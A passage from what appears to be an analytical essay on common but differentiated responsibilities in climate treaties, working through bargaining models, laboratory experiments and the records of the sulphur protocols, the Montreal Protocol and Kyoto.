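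The court also settled, as far as an advisory opinion can, the old argument over whether past emissions should count. It held that an equitable division of burdens should take account of states' past and current contributions to emissions, their capabilities, and their economic and social development. Rajamani considers this a significant step because the treaties contained so little to support it. The phrase "historical responsibility" appears only once in the decisions governments have taken under them, in the Cancun Agreements of 2010. Mexico, which chaired that conference, had drafted the text itself and presented it in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

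The court was more cautious about liability. It held that CBDR "does not establish new obligations", although it guides how states and judges should interpret existing ones, including some outside the climate treaties. It declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle as part of the applicable law. Rajamani observes that when the court considered what care customary law requires states to take to prevent serious environmental harm, it concentrated on capability and left out past emissions, an omission she finds telling. The court thus rejected the American objections of 1992 on history but supported the narrower point that CBDR by itself creates no legal debt.

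Governments also disagreed about whether a country's category is fixed. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The phrase had entered the negotiations a year earlier, soon after a joint statement by the United States and China. According to Rajamani, China and India argued that the phrase made no meaningful difference to the categories, because capabilities had always changed over time. The United States argued that it made the categories dynamic.

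The court came closer to the American interpretation. It concluded that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. It placed others in between, including states, which it did not name, that have developed considerably since 1992. Some of these now emit a great deal and are able to do something about it.

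The Chinese judge Xue Hanqin objected to this middle group. By her count it contains 110 developing states, and she argued that without credible criteria it has no legal basis in the treaties. Rajamani agrees that there are no criteria but replies that the other categories never had any either. The Indian judge Dalveer Bhandari and the American judge Sarah Cleveland jointly warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". Judges at the court sit as individuals, so these opinions are poor evidence of what their governments would accept. No institution places countries on the spectrum, and under the Paris Agreement each state judges for itself where it belongs.

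### Lighter duties, later duties and no duties

CBDR supports giving states different duties, which could mean a lighter duty, a later one or none at all. Past contribution mainly supports a lighter duty. A state that produced 2% of past emissions owes less than one that produced 20%, but it still owes something, and its share grows if it goes on emitting faster than others. Shares can still change considerably, since 42% of all emissions up to 2019 came after 1989. Only the very poorest countries have contributed so little that it makes little difference whether they have a target.

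Limited capability is a better argument for a later duty, or for one that comes with help. A country that lacks money or expertise can wait until it has them or until somebody provides them. The Montreal Protocol's later deadlines for developing countries followed this logic. So did the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, which came into force in 1995. Developed countries had to comply by 1996, developing countries by 2000 and the least developed by 2006. Members later extended the deadline for the least developed countries to 2013 and then to 2021. Cullet sees the extensions as confirming that the poorest countries still needed different treatment. They also show how repeated postponement can turn a later duty into no duty.

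The best argument for having no emissions limit, at least for a while, is the need to develop, because a cap could slow the spread of electricity, transport and industry where people lack them. But a state with many poor citizens may also have steel companies that could afford cleaner plants. Cullet himself wants differential treatment to benefit the most disadvantaged people in every country, which is hard to achieve by exempting a whole economy.

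Critics often add that such exemptions should be temporary. Cullet accepts this in theory but argues that global inequality has hardly changed. He reports that developing countries had 30% of world output in 1974 and 32% some four decades later. His figures on development support his argument less well, because the gap in average scores between the least and most developed groups narrowed by about 15% between 1980 and 2014. The average rose from 0.315 to 0.505 in the least developed group and from 0.773 to 0.896 in the most developed. Even if group averages justify differentiation in general, they don't show that a particular country still needs it.

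On these grounds, Kyoto was right to set no target for Malawi, which had low emissions, low capability and widespread poverty. Giving the same complete exemption to every country outside Annex I, including South Korea and Mexico, is harder to defend. The best defence is that rich countries had promised to take the lead and had not yet done so, so an exemption in the first period was only a delay. But the protocol provided for later targets only for Annex I countries. Other countries could volunteer to join them, but no level of income or emissions would have required them to. A treaty faithful to CBDR could have specified such a level in 1997 without imposing any new targets that year. Senator Byrd's proposal of modest first commitments was also compatible with CBDR.

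## The case for duties fitted to what each state will accept

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Australia had a lighter target than Romania. That difference may make sense as bargaining, though neither responsibility for the problem nor capability to solve it justifies it. If a reluctant state will join only with a light duty, and a small contribution from it is better than none, the others can accept that and take on heavier duties themselves. This defence of unequal duties depends only on whether every state whose consent matters prefers the treaty to what would happen without one.

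### Letting the reluctant state in

Many political scientists have thought that a treaty with more members must be weaker. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this belief to an "identical-policy assumption" that all members must set their policies at the same level. He illustrates it with an earlier model in which eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single level for all. If all eleven join, the majority settles on the level the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing join, it settles on the stricter level the third state prefers, so keeping the others out seems better.

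Gilligan argues that admitting a less willing state need not weaken the other members' commitments if each member can have a different limit. Suppose two states on a shared sea are willing to pollute very little and a third is not. The third state wants a high limit for itself but does not want its neighbours to pollute more, so relaxing their limits would not persuade it to join.

In his own model, each state has a level of harmful activity, *z*ᵢ, that it would choose if left alone. It loses more the further it moves from that level, and more the higher the other states' levels are:

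*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − the sum of the other states' *x*ⱼ²,

where *x*ᵢ is the level it actually adopts. One state proposes a treaty, naming the members and a limit *c*ᵢ for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and chance decides who makes the next proposal.

The proposer wants the best treaty for itself but faces two constraints. Under the participation constraint, each invited state must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing and waiting for the next round, when it might make the proposal itself. Under the compliance constraint, each member must do at least as well by obeying as by cheating, because no world government will enforce the treaty. If one member cheats, the others punish it by going back to their old levels for a fixed number of periods. A member will therefore obey if

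(*z*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² ≤ *ρ* × the sum of (*z*ⱼ² − *c*ⱼ²) over the other members.

The left side is what a state loses by restraining itself, and the sum is what it gains from the other states' restraint. The number *ρ* is below 1 and rises with the length of the punishment and with how much states care about the future.

Gilligan then considers five states. Four would choose a level of 1, and the fifth would choose a level of 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

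| Level of harmful activity | No treaty | Treaty with all five | Treaty without state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (proposer) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including state 5, the reluctant state, reduces the total by more than a third compared with leaving it out, and most of the other members also make larger cuts. Even a moderate cut by state 5 benefits states 2, 3 and 4, so the proposer can require more of them before they would refuse. Each of their cuts also benefits the other members, so the proposer can then require a little more again.

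The distribution of duties is unattractive. State 5 does the most harm but reduces it by only a third, while states 2, 3 and 4 reduce theirs by 89%. State 5's reluctance makes their duties heavier, since their limits would have been 0.25 instead of 0.11 if it had been like the rest. State 1 has the same preferences as those three but cuts its harm by only about half, because it wrote the draft. Duties fitted to what states will accept therefore reflect bargaining power as well as reluctance.

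The result also depends heavily on the requirement of unanimity. State 5 scores −0.74 inside the treaty and would score −0.55 outside it if the other four went ahead, so it would rather stay out and benefit from their restraint. It joins only because, in the model, its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since most real treaties can take effect without every relevant state. With many parties, a state may still prefer no duty to a light one, a problem that does not arise when there are only two.

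Gilligan points out that the founders of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, invited many states in 1947 and admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries in the world. By contrast, the European Union members planning a single currency needed one monetary policy, and they discussed going ahead without some of the other members. These examples fit his argument, but he chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

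### Two states that value restraint differently

The same logic appears in the two-state model used earlier for equal parties. Each state receives *b*ᵢ times the total restraint, minus half the square of its own restraint. When both states valued restraint equally, a common standard suited them both. In this example, again with invented numbers, *b*₁ = 3 and *b*₂ = 1, so state 1 values restraint three times as much as state 2.

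Without a deal, state 1 chooses restraint of 3 and state 2 chooses restraint of 1. State 1 gets 3 × 4 − 4.5 = 7.5, and state 2 gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

Under a common standard *s*, state 2 gets 2*s* − *s*²/2, which is at most 2, well below the 3.5 it gets with no treaty. A floor that state 1 may exceed doesn't help, because at any floor between 1 and 3, state 1 still does 3 and state 2 bears a higher cost. State 2 will accept only a floor of 1 or lower, which doesn't change what either state does.

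Now suppose the treaty requires 5 from state 1 and 2.5 from state 2. State 1 gets 3 × 7.5 − 12.5 = 10, and state 2 gets 7.5 − 3.125 = 4.375. Both are better off, and total restraint rises from 4 to 7.5.

To see why this works, let state 1 add *e*₁ to the restraint it would choose alone and state 2 add *e*₂. Their gains over having no deal are

state 1: 3*e*₂ − *e*₁²/2, and state 2: *e*₁ − *e*₂²/2.

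A state that has already gone as far as it wants loses almost nothing by going slightly further, because the squared term is tiny for a small step. The other state gets the full benefit of that step. So if both states value restraint at all, some exchange of small steps will suit them both, however different the values they place on it. A common standard fails because state 2 has to move from 1 to 3 before state 1 has to do anything extra.

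How different can the states be before a common standard stops working? Without a deal, state 2 gets

*b*₂(*b*₁ + *b*₂) − *b*₂²/2 = *b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₂²/2.

Under a common standard it gets 2*b*₂*s* − *s*²/2. It likes this best at *s* = 2*b*₂, where it gets 2*b*₂². It can accept a common standard only if

2*b*₂² ≥ *b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₂²/2, which simplifies to *b*₁ ≤ 1.5*b*₂.

State 1 gains from that standard throughout this range, so only state 2 might reject it. A common standard can work if state 1 values restraint at most 1.5 times as much as state 2 does, and at exactly that ratio state 2 is indifferent. The exact threshold depends on the shape of the cost curve, but the general point that a common standard works only for similar states does not.

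This argument counts against equal levels of restraint, but not against every rule that is worded identically for both states. If both promised to increase their restraint by a third, state 1's would rise to 4 and state 2's to about 1.33. State 1 would get 8 and state 2 about 4.44, so both would accept. But total restraint would be only 5.33, and the states would have to agree on a baseline, which the advocates of a single carbon price hoped to avoid.

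Each state must also have reason not to cheat on the unequal deal. If state 2 went back to 1 while state 1 kept its promise, state 2 would gain 1.125 in that period. If state 1 then abandoned the treaty, state 2 would lose 0.875 in every later period. State 1 would gain 2 by cheating and then lose 2.5 a period. State 2 therefore has to value the future more than state 1 has to for its promise to be credible, even though state 2 has the lighter duty.

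### Equal duties with a payment

Defenders of uniform rules have a good answer to this example, which is to set both duties at 4 and have state 1 pay state 2. Before any payment, state 1 gets 3 × 8 − 8 = 16 and state 2 gets 8 − 8 = 0. State 2 needs at least 3.5 to match what it would have without a deal, and state 1 can afford up to 8.5, so any payment in that range leaves neither state worse off.

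This remedy also gives the two states more in total, 16 compared with 14.375 under duties of 5 and 2.5. Those unequal duties are wasteful because the states have the same costs, yet state 1's last unit of effort costs 5 while state 2's costs only 2.5. With a payment of 6, state 1 gets 10, the same as under the unequal duties, and state 2 gets 6 instead of 4.375. Unequal duties are therefore second best if money can move freely between the parties.

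Money often cannot move freely between states. State 1's legislature might reject the payment, or approve it one year and stop it the next. A payment also makes cheating more tempting. If state 2 took the money and went back to 1, it would gain 4.5 in that period, four times what it would gain by cheating on the unequal deal. And if the two states are military rivals, state 2 could spend the money on weapons. A lighter duty gives state 2 nothing to spend elsewhere except what it saves by doing less.

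### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

All of this assumes that each state cares only about its own result, but rivals often care about relative gains, or what they gain compared with each other. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco made this concern central to his case against optimism about international cooperation. In Lieshout's summary of the argument (*Neo-institutional realism*, 1992), states have no higher authority to protect them, so their security depends on their power relative to others. A state may therefore turn down a treaty that would bring it large benefits if it expects its partner to gain more.

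One can add this to the example by supposing that each state subtracts some fraction *w* of its rival's gain from its own. Under duties of 5 and 2.5, state 1 gains 2.5 over having no deal and state 2 gains 0.875. State 2 rejects the deal if

0.875 − 2.5*w* < 0,

that is, if *w* is above 0.35. It needs to care only about a third as much about its rival's gain as about its own for the agreement to fail.

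The states can fix this by changing the duties. If state 2 has to do only 2.1, its gain rises to 1.395 and state 1's falls to 1.3. Both states now accept the deal until *w* reaches about 0.93, when state 1 rejects it. Total restraint falls only from 7.5 to 7.1. Rivals may therefore need duties that balance their gains as well as reflect how much each wants restraint, and this balancing may reduce total restraint fairly little. At *w* = 1, where one state's gain completely cancels the other's, no treaty can appeal to both.

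Grieco's own formula, which is slightly different, takes a state's payoff and subtracts a coefficient, *k*, times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own. Under this formula, state 2 would reject the first deal if *k* exceeded about 0.54. Lieshout points out that the formula permits more cooperation than Grieco's argument suggests. If a state expects 25 from a deal, its partner expects 60 and *k* is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, and the state cooperates despite gaining less than half as much as its partner.

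Lieshout also thinks Grieco neglects how bad the alternative to agreement may be. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. This argument is persuasive when the danger threatens the reluctant state itself, but weaker when the danger only makes agreement more valuable to both sides. If both states' gains double, the ratio between them does not change, and therefore neither does the breaking point of 0.35.

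How much weight states put on relative gains seems to depend on who is negotiating. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concludes that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more. It also matters less when the parties do not start out in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. The two-state example is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither condition applies to it. *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that the importance people attach to relative gains varies with their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation. The Open University's teaching text *China and the USA* likewise suggests that governments worry more about relative gains when they face a powerful and antagonistic rival.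 These sources do not give a value for *w*, but they suggest that it is higher in negotiations between Washington and Beijing than in those between friendly governments.

### The price of tailoring

Fitting duties to each state also takes time and information. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare this burden with that of treating every state alike. They imagine a founder, such as a powerful state, that offers others incentives to join an agreement. If it must offer everyone the same terms, those terms have to satisfy the member with the highest compliance costs. All the others then receive more than they needed, an excess they call the "member surplus". Separate deals avoid the surplus, but the founder has to negotiate, monitor and enforce each one.

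In a hypothetical example, three states would join a treaty for payments of 1, 2 and 9. A single treaty with equal payments would cost the founder 27, while three separate deals would cost 12. A common treaty paying the first two states 2 each, plus a separate deal with the third, would cost 13. The founder also pays a fixed cost for each agreement.

| Fixed cost per agreement | One treaty | Three separate deals | Common treaty plus one special deal |
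|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 14 |
| 6 | 33 | 30 | 25 |
| 20 | 47 | 72 | 53 |

The founder should tailor every agreement when agreements take little work to make, and offer one treaty when they take a great deal. In between, it should use standard terms for most states and special terms for the most reluctant. It might also decide that including the third state is not worth 9 and leave it out.

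The founder pays money in this version, but the same argument applies to duties. A uniform duty light enough for the most reluctant state to accept lets all the others do less than they would have agreed to, and that difference is also a kind of member surplus.

Tailoring works much less well when states can hide their costs. If the founder doesn't know which state needs 9, all three can claim to need it. The founder then pays 27 anyway and gains nothing from negotiating three times. Thompson and Verdier conjecture that it should instead make everyone the same offer. States with low enough costs will accept, the rest will refuse, and none will gain by exaggerating. In the two-state example, state 2 would have accepted a duty of 2.5, but its payoff would rise from 4.375 to 4.895 if it could convince state 1 that relative gains made anything above 2.1 impossible. Fitting duties to what states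 will accept gives every government a reason to appear more reluctant than it is, and this seems to be the approach's most serious weakness.

Thompson and Verdier apply their theory to four areas of international law, including investment, human rights and trade. More than 2,700 bilateral treaties govern foreign investment, and governments can easily adapt a standard model for each one. In human rights, governments rely mainly on broad treaties with the same terms for all. Abuses in one country do relatively little direct harm to others, so other governments will not offer much to secure special deals. Trade combines a common framework with many separate agreements. An earlier version of their paper, *Multi-Lateralisms* (2010), adds that the investment regime appears no weaker than the trade regime, so tailored agreements are not necessarily weak.

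Thompson and Verdier's climate case is the closest to the present argument. After the Kyoto targets had been set, Japan, Canada and Russia got permission to count more carbon sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide, towards their targets. This made compliance substantially cheaper and meant that they had to cut their emissions by less. According to Thompson and Verdier, it was a major concession by the European Union and got all three holdouts to ratify.

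These cases make the theory plausible but don't prove it. Thompson and Verdier themselves judged whether costs were high or low in each area, and four areas are too few to rule out other explanations. For instance, powerful states may prefer separate deals because weaker governments bargain better as a group.

### Duties that states choose themselves

Under the Paris Agreement, governments avoided negotiating each country's duty by letting each country write its own. This approach, called self-differentiation, brought in far more states than Kyoto had. Thompson and Verdier count only 38 countries that had taken on binding targets under Kyoto. Will (2020), in *The Specification of Rules of Differentiation in the NDCs*, reports that by March 2020, 186 of the 188 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted a first pledge, called a nationally determined contribution.

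One objection is that a state may promise only what it would have done anyway. In the two-state example, states that chose their own duties would choose 3 and 1. Both could keep their promises, and the result would be the same as with no treaty. Duties of 5 and 2.5 improve on this only because each state's extra effort is conditional on the other's. A negotiated list of unequal duties includes that exchange, but a collection of separate pledges need not. Economists who favour a common carbon price make the same complaint about individual pledges, and advocates of negotiated unequal duties should agree with them on this point.

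Voigt and Ferreira (2016) give a more favourable account in *‘Dynamic Differentiation’*, arguing that the Paris Agreement differentiates between countries in its provisions on mitigation, finance and transparency, as well as through the pledges. It also contains two principles meant to strengthen the pledges over time. Each new pledge should go beyond the last, which they call progression, and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". They interpret highest possible ambition as a duty of care, under which a government must act in proportion to the risk and do what its responsibility and best capabilities allow. They hope that repeated rounds of pledges will help governments learn from one another and gradually cooperate more.

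Repeated rounds could restore some of the missing exchange. If state 1 moved from 3 to 3.5 and state 2 responded by moving from 1 to 1.3, both would be better off, and they could then take another step. But state 1 would have to move first without assurance of a response, or threaten convincingly to move back if state 2 did not follow. Voigt and Ferreira wrote in the year after the agreement, which they had helped negotiate for Norway and Brazil respectively. Their account is therefore better evidence of what the negotiators intended than of what governments later did.

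It is also hard to tell whether a country has met such a standard. Will argues that the parties never agreed on the criteria for dividing the effort or their weights, so nobody can say how far any single party is complying. In her example, one group of analysts, the Climate Action Tracker, rated Morocco's pledge as consistent with 1.5°C of warming, while another, the Paris Equity Check, associated it with 2.6°C. Other governments can see whether Morocco has submitted a pledge, but they have no agreed way to decide whether it is doing its share. Progression is easier to check, at least where successive pledges use the same measure, but a country that began with a very weak pledge can satisfy it with a slightly stronger one.

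## Whether unequal duties have produced more restraint

In the two-state models, a common standard works better when the parties value restraint about equally, and unequal duties work better when they do not. Evidence on which works better in practice comes from laboratory experiments and a few environmental treaties. Experiments let researchers change one rule at a time, though the bargainers are mostly students with a few euros at stake. The treaties bound real governments, but they usually combined unequal duties with money, trade rules or new technology.

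### Students bargaining over a common minimum

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports the most direct test. Ockenfels had already argued for a common carbon price with Cramton and MacKay, so he was hardly neutral, but he and Schmidt preregistered their design. In 2018 they tested 500 people in groups of four at a laboratory in Munich. Players could keep their money or invest it in a group project, and in the main version they differed in wealth and in how much the project paid them.

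| Player | Starting money | Most the player could invest | Return on each unit that anyone invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0.4 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 0.4 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 0.6 |

Each unit invested costs 1 and returns at most 0.8 to the person who invests it, so nobody profits from their own investment. The group does best when its members invest 300 units in total.

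Before investing, players chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to make proposals. Under individual commitments, which resemble the Paris Agreement, each player promised only their own amount. Under a tailored agreement, the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate amount for each of them. Under a uniform minimum, each negotiator proposed one amount for all of them, and the lowest proposal became binding, as in Underdal's law. Each person played five rounds under the same rules, with new partners each round.

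Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran a version in which nobody had to keep a promise, and another in which all four players were identical.

| Average investment, as a share of the best total | Individual commitments | Tailored list | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different players, binding promises | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Different players, promises not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, binding promises | 41% | 58% | 57% |

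When the players differed, the uniform minimum did far better than either alternative, and it did better without enforcement than the other two did with enforcement. Nearly as many people joined the negotiations under the uniform rule (82%) as under the tailored one (88%).

The tailored list failed mainly because players could not agree on one. Only 43% of those negotiations succeeded. Those that succeeded produced commitments worth 87% of the best total, close to the 89% that negotiators reached under the uniform minimum. When the players were identical, an equal split was the obvious list to choose, and the tailored rule did as well as the uniform one. This supports Weitzman's conjecture that a single number is easier to agree on than many. Most players said afterwards that they had not needed more time, but a three-minute negotiation on a computer cannot show what diplomats might agree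 on over several years with a chairman to draft compromises.

A more serious limitation of the experiment as a test of the least willing party's influence is that none of the players was very unwilling. If all four negotiate, raising the minimum by one unit costs player A 1 and returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Schmidt and Ockenfels calculate that A and B should want a minimum of 85, and C and D should want 75. The lower of these, 75 each, gives exactly the best total of 300. A selfish player would want a minimum of zero only if their return from each unit contributed were below 0.25, and no player's return was that low. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, so it may be better to start with a club of the main economies.

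Their numbers also point the other way when only two parties negotiate. Suppose A and C are the only ones who do. A unit on the common minimum now returns 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to A, who should therefore propose zero. But if C invests 80 and A invests 40, then

C gains 0.8 × 120 − 80 = 16, and A gains 0.4 × 120 − 40 = 8.

Unequal duties make both parties better off where a uniform minimum should produce nothing. Most negotiations in the experiment had three or four members, so the experiment offers little evidence on how real pairs behave. The two-party case matters more than the experiment's main result for a treaty between two powers that value restraint differently.

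### One number with unequal shares

An earlier experiment, with larger differences between the players, had a different result. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules*, put 336 students in Magdeburg into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round. For every token anyone in the group contributed, two members each got back 0.7 tokens and the other two each got back 0.3.

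Kesternich and colleagues let players in some groups contribute what they liked. In the other groups, each player first proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal bound everyone it applied to. These groups used one of three rules. Under the first, the minimum was the same contribution for every player. Under the second, high-benefit and low-benefit players set separate minimums for their own type. Under the third, players proposed a minimum total for the whole group, and a formula divided it so that everyone would end with the same payoff.

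The formula required each high-benefit player to contribute 45% of the total and each low-benefit player 5%. Every token contributed then brought each player a net gain of 0.25, since 0.7 − 0.45 and 0.3 − 0.05 both equal 0.25. The high-benefit players ran out of tokens when the total reached 44.4, so the two low-benefit players had to supply any further tokens.

| Rule (averages over the last five rounds) | Contribution by each high-benefit player | Contribution by each low-benefit player | Payoffs (high, low) |
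|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 5.8 | 2.0 | 25.1, 22.7 |
| Same minimum for all | 7.0 | 5.7 | 30.9, 21.9 |
| Separate minimums | 9.9 | 3.7 | 29.1, 24.5 |
| Equal-payoff formula | 16.4 | 3.4 | 31.3, 28.5 |

The most unequal duties produced the most restraint. Groups contributed about 40 tokens under the equal-payoff formula and about 25 when every player had the same minimum. The low-benefit players earned much more under the formula than under any other rule. The high-benefit players contributed nearly five times as much as the others under the formula, and earned about as much as they did under equal contributions.

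Under the same minimum, selfish players should all have proposed the full 20, for a group contribution of 80, because even a low-benefit player gets back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for each token added to the minimum. In fact, the proposals averaged about 11, and the lowest of the four averaged about 5, probably because players disliked unequal gains. If everyone contributes 20, the low-benefit players finish with 24 and the high-benefit players with 56.

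This resembles the problem of relative gains between rivals, though the students had no reason to fear one another. It may also help to explain why a uniform minimum worked in Munich. Under the best uniform minimum there, the player who gained most would gain less than four times as much as the one who gained least, whereas in Magdeburg the ratio was nine to one. But the players in Munich also had three minutes to watch one another's proposals and revise their own, while those in Magdeburg each made one proposal without seeing the others. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered.

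The high-benefit players contributed 9.9 tokens each when they set a separate minimum by themselves, although contributing everything was in their own interest. They contributed 16.4 when the other players were in the same scheme, even though the others contributed very little. A small duty for the reluctant party may therefore make a heavy duty easier for the willing party to accept.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because under the successful rule in each, players had to agree on only one number. The tailored negotiations in Munich required agreement on one number for each negotiator. In Magdeburg, the experimenters supplied the formula and players decided only the total. The results support unequal duties set by an agreed formula much more strongly than individually negotiated duties.

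Someone still has to choose the burden-sharing rule. Kesternich, Gallier and Sturm later let groups vote on it. Groups that agreed on a rule did better. In groups that failed to agree, cooperation collapsed, and they did worse than groups that had never been offered a rule. On average, groups still benefited from having the vote.

Agreeing on unequal duties may be hard because people have no shared idea of a fair division. In Reuben and Riedl, *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, people with no stake in the outcome had firm but conflicting views about fair contributions. All the groups in that experiment drifted towards contributing nothing when members could not punish one another, but with punishment, different members settled into different, stable contributions. This suggests that unequal duties can last if the parties can enforce them.

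Some evidence also suggests that unequal minimums work when they are imposed rather than negotiated. In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, experimenters required players of differing wealth to contribute a minimum, which was either the same amount for everyone, the same share of each player's wealth, or a share that rose with wealth. Minimums could raise average contributions, especially when richer players had to contribute a larger share. But the players did not have to agree to these minimums, and getting parties to agree is the problem that unequal duties are supposed to solve.

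### A uniform sulphur cut and its successor

European governments have tried both uniform and unequal duties to reduce sulphur emissions. The 1985 sulphur protocol set a uniform 30% cut. Britain, Poland and the United States, all large emitters, stayed out. The 21 countries that joined met the target easily, and together they cut their emissions by more than half.

The protocol may not have caused much of this. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) compared members with non-members, allowing for the greater likelihood that countries already inclined to cut emissions would join. It found that members had cut their emissions substantially but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Underdal's law would lead one to expect roughly this kind of standard, which willing states can exceed without trying and unwilling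 states refuse.

The second protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own target. Negotiators started from critical loads, which are estimates of how much acid an area's soil and water can absorb without damage. Computer models estimated how much sulphur each country sent to each part of Europe and what cutting those emissions would cost. Negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the acid falling in 1990 and the critical loads, at the lowest total cost. A country whose emissions fell on sensitive Scandinavian lakes therefore had to do more than one whose emissions fell on soils that could neutralise them.

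The resulting targets varied widely. By 2000, Germany was to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels, Britain by 50% and Spain by 35%. Bargaining also affected the targets. The model implied a cut of nearly 80% for Britain by 2000, but Britain agreed to reach 80% only by 2010.

Britain joined and accepted a much larger cut than the one it had refused in 1985, which seems a success for unequal duties. European sulphur emissions then continued to fall steeply, but other changes may also have contributed. The European Community's directive on combustion plants already bound Britain, its newly privatised electricity companies were replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons, and heavy industry was shrinking in eastern Europe. The two protocols show that governments can negotiate a long list of different targets when they share a scientific method for drawing up the first draft, but not how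 much the protocols themselves lowered emissions.

### Delay, money and substitutes under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of any treaty with unequal duties. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, and every UN member has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

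The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. Its use could grow during the delay, as long as it stayed below that level. Developing countries eventually had to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), as rich countries had.

The later deadline for developing countries was enough for Mexico, which ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988. China and India, whose refrigerator markets were about to grow enormously, stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the later deadline was not enough for them without money.

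The protocol put pressure on them through trade as well as through the fund. It barred its members from trading the listed chemicals with countries outside it, with the threat of extending the ban to products such as refrigerators. Staying out was therefore costly, and became more so with each new member. Kyoto had no comparable trade restrictions.

Substitutes also made compliance cheap. Chemical companies developed replacements for most uses within a few years, and the largest producers expected to sell them. American officials had estimated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would exceed the cost of the cuts many times over, even if the United States acted alone. Rich countries would therefore probably have made large cuts without any developing country's help. The unequal duties had to keep poorer countries from replacing the CFCs that rich countries gave up. This effect came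 slowly, since China's production grew well into the 1990s.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment extends the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the earlier chemicals and are powerful greenhouse gases. It divides countries into four groups. Each country measures its cuts against its average use in the base years, plus an allowance for an older class of coolants.

| Group | Base years | First limit | Last scheduled cut |
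|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

The last group's schedule reflects what its members would accept, not what they were capable of. The group includes Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the richest countries in the world, while much poorer African states accepted the earlier schedule. Its members are hot countries that depend on air conditioning or expect to, and they held out for more time.

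The Kigali Amendment also creates an awkward incentive. India's group is still in its base years, so countries in the group that use more HFCs now will have larger allowances later. It is too early to know how much restraint the amendment will produce, because this group has no limit until 2028.

### Estimates of what Kyoto achieved

At first sight, studies of Kyoto's effects contradict one another.

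In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final accounts for 2008 to 2012. All 36 countries that participated fully complied with the protocol, and only nine had to buy allowances or credits to do so. The 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tons a year less than their targets allowed. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tons of that to "hot air", the surplus allowances of former communist countries whose industries collapsed after 1990. Those countries would have met their targets without any climate policy.

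Compliance is therefore weak evidence of what the treaty changed. Measuring its effect requires an estimate of what the countries with targets would have emitted without it. In *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, Maamoun (2019) based this estimate on the emissions of countries without targets and concluded that the protocol had reduced emissions by about 7%.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, also found that countries with targets reduced their domestic emissions by about 7%, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. But when they counted the carbon released in making the goods each country consumed, wherever those goods were made, countries with targets had not reduced their emissions. Emissions from imported goods had offset the domestic reduction, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions had risen by about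 14 percentage points. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on total world emissions.

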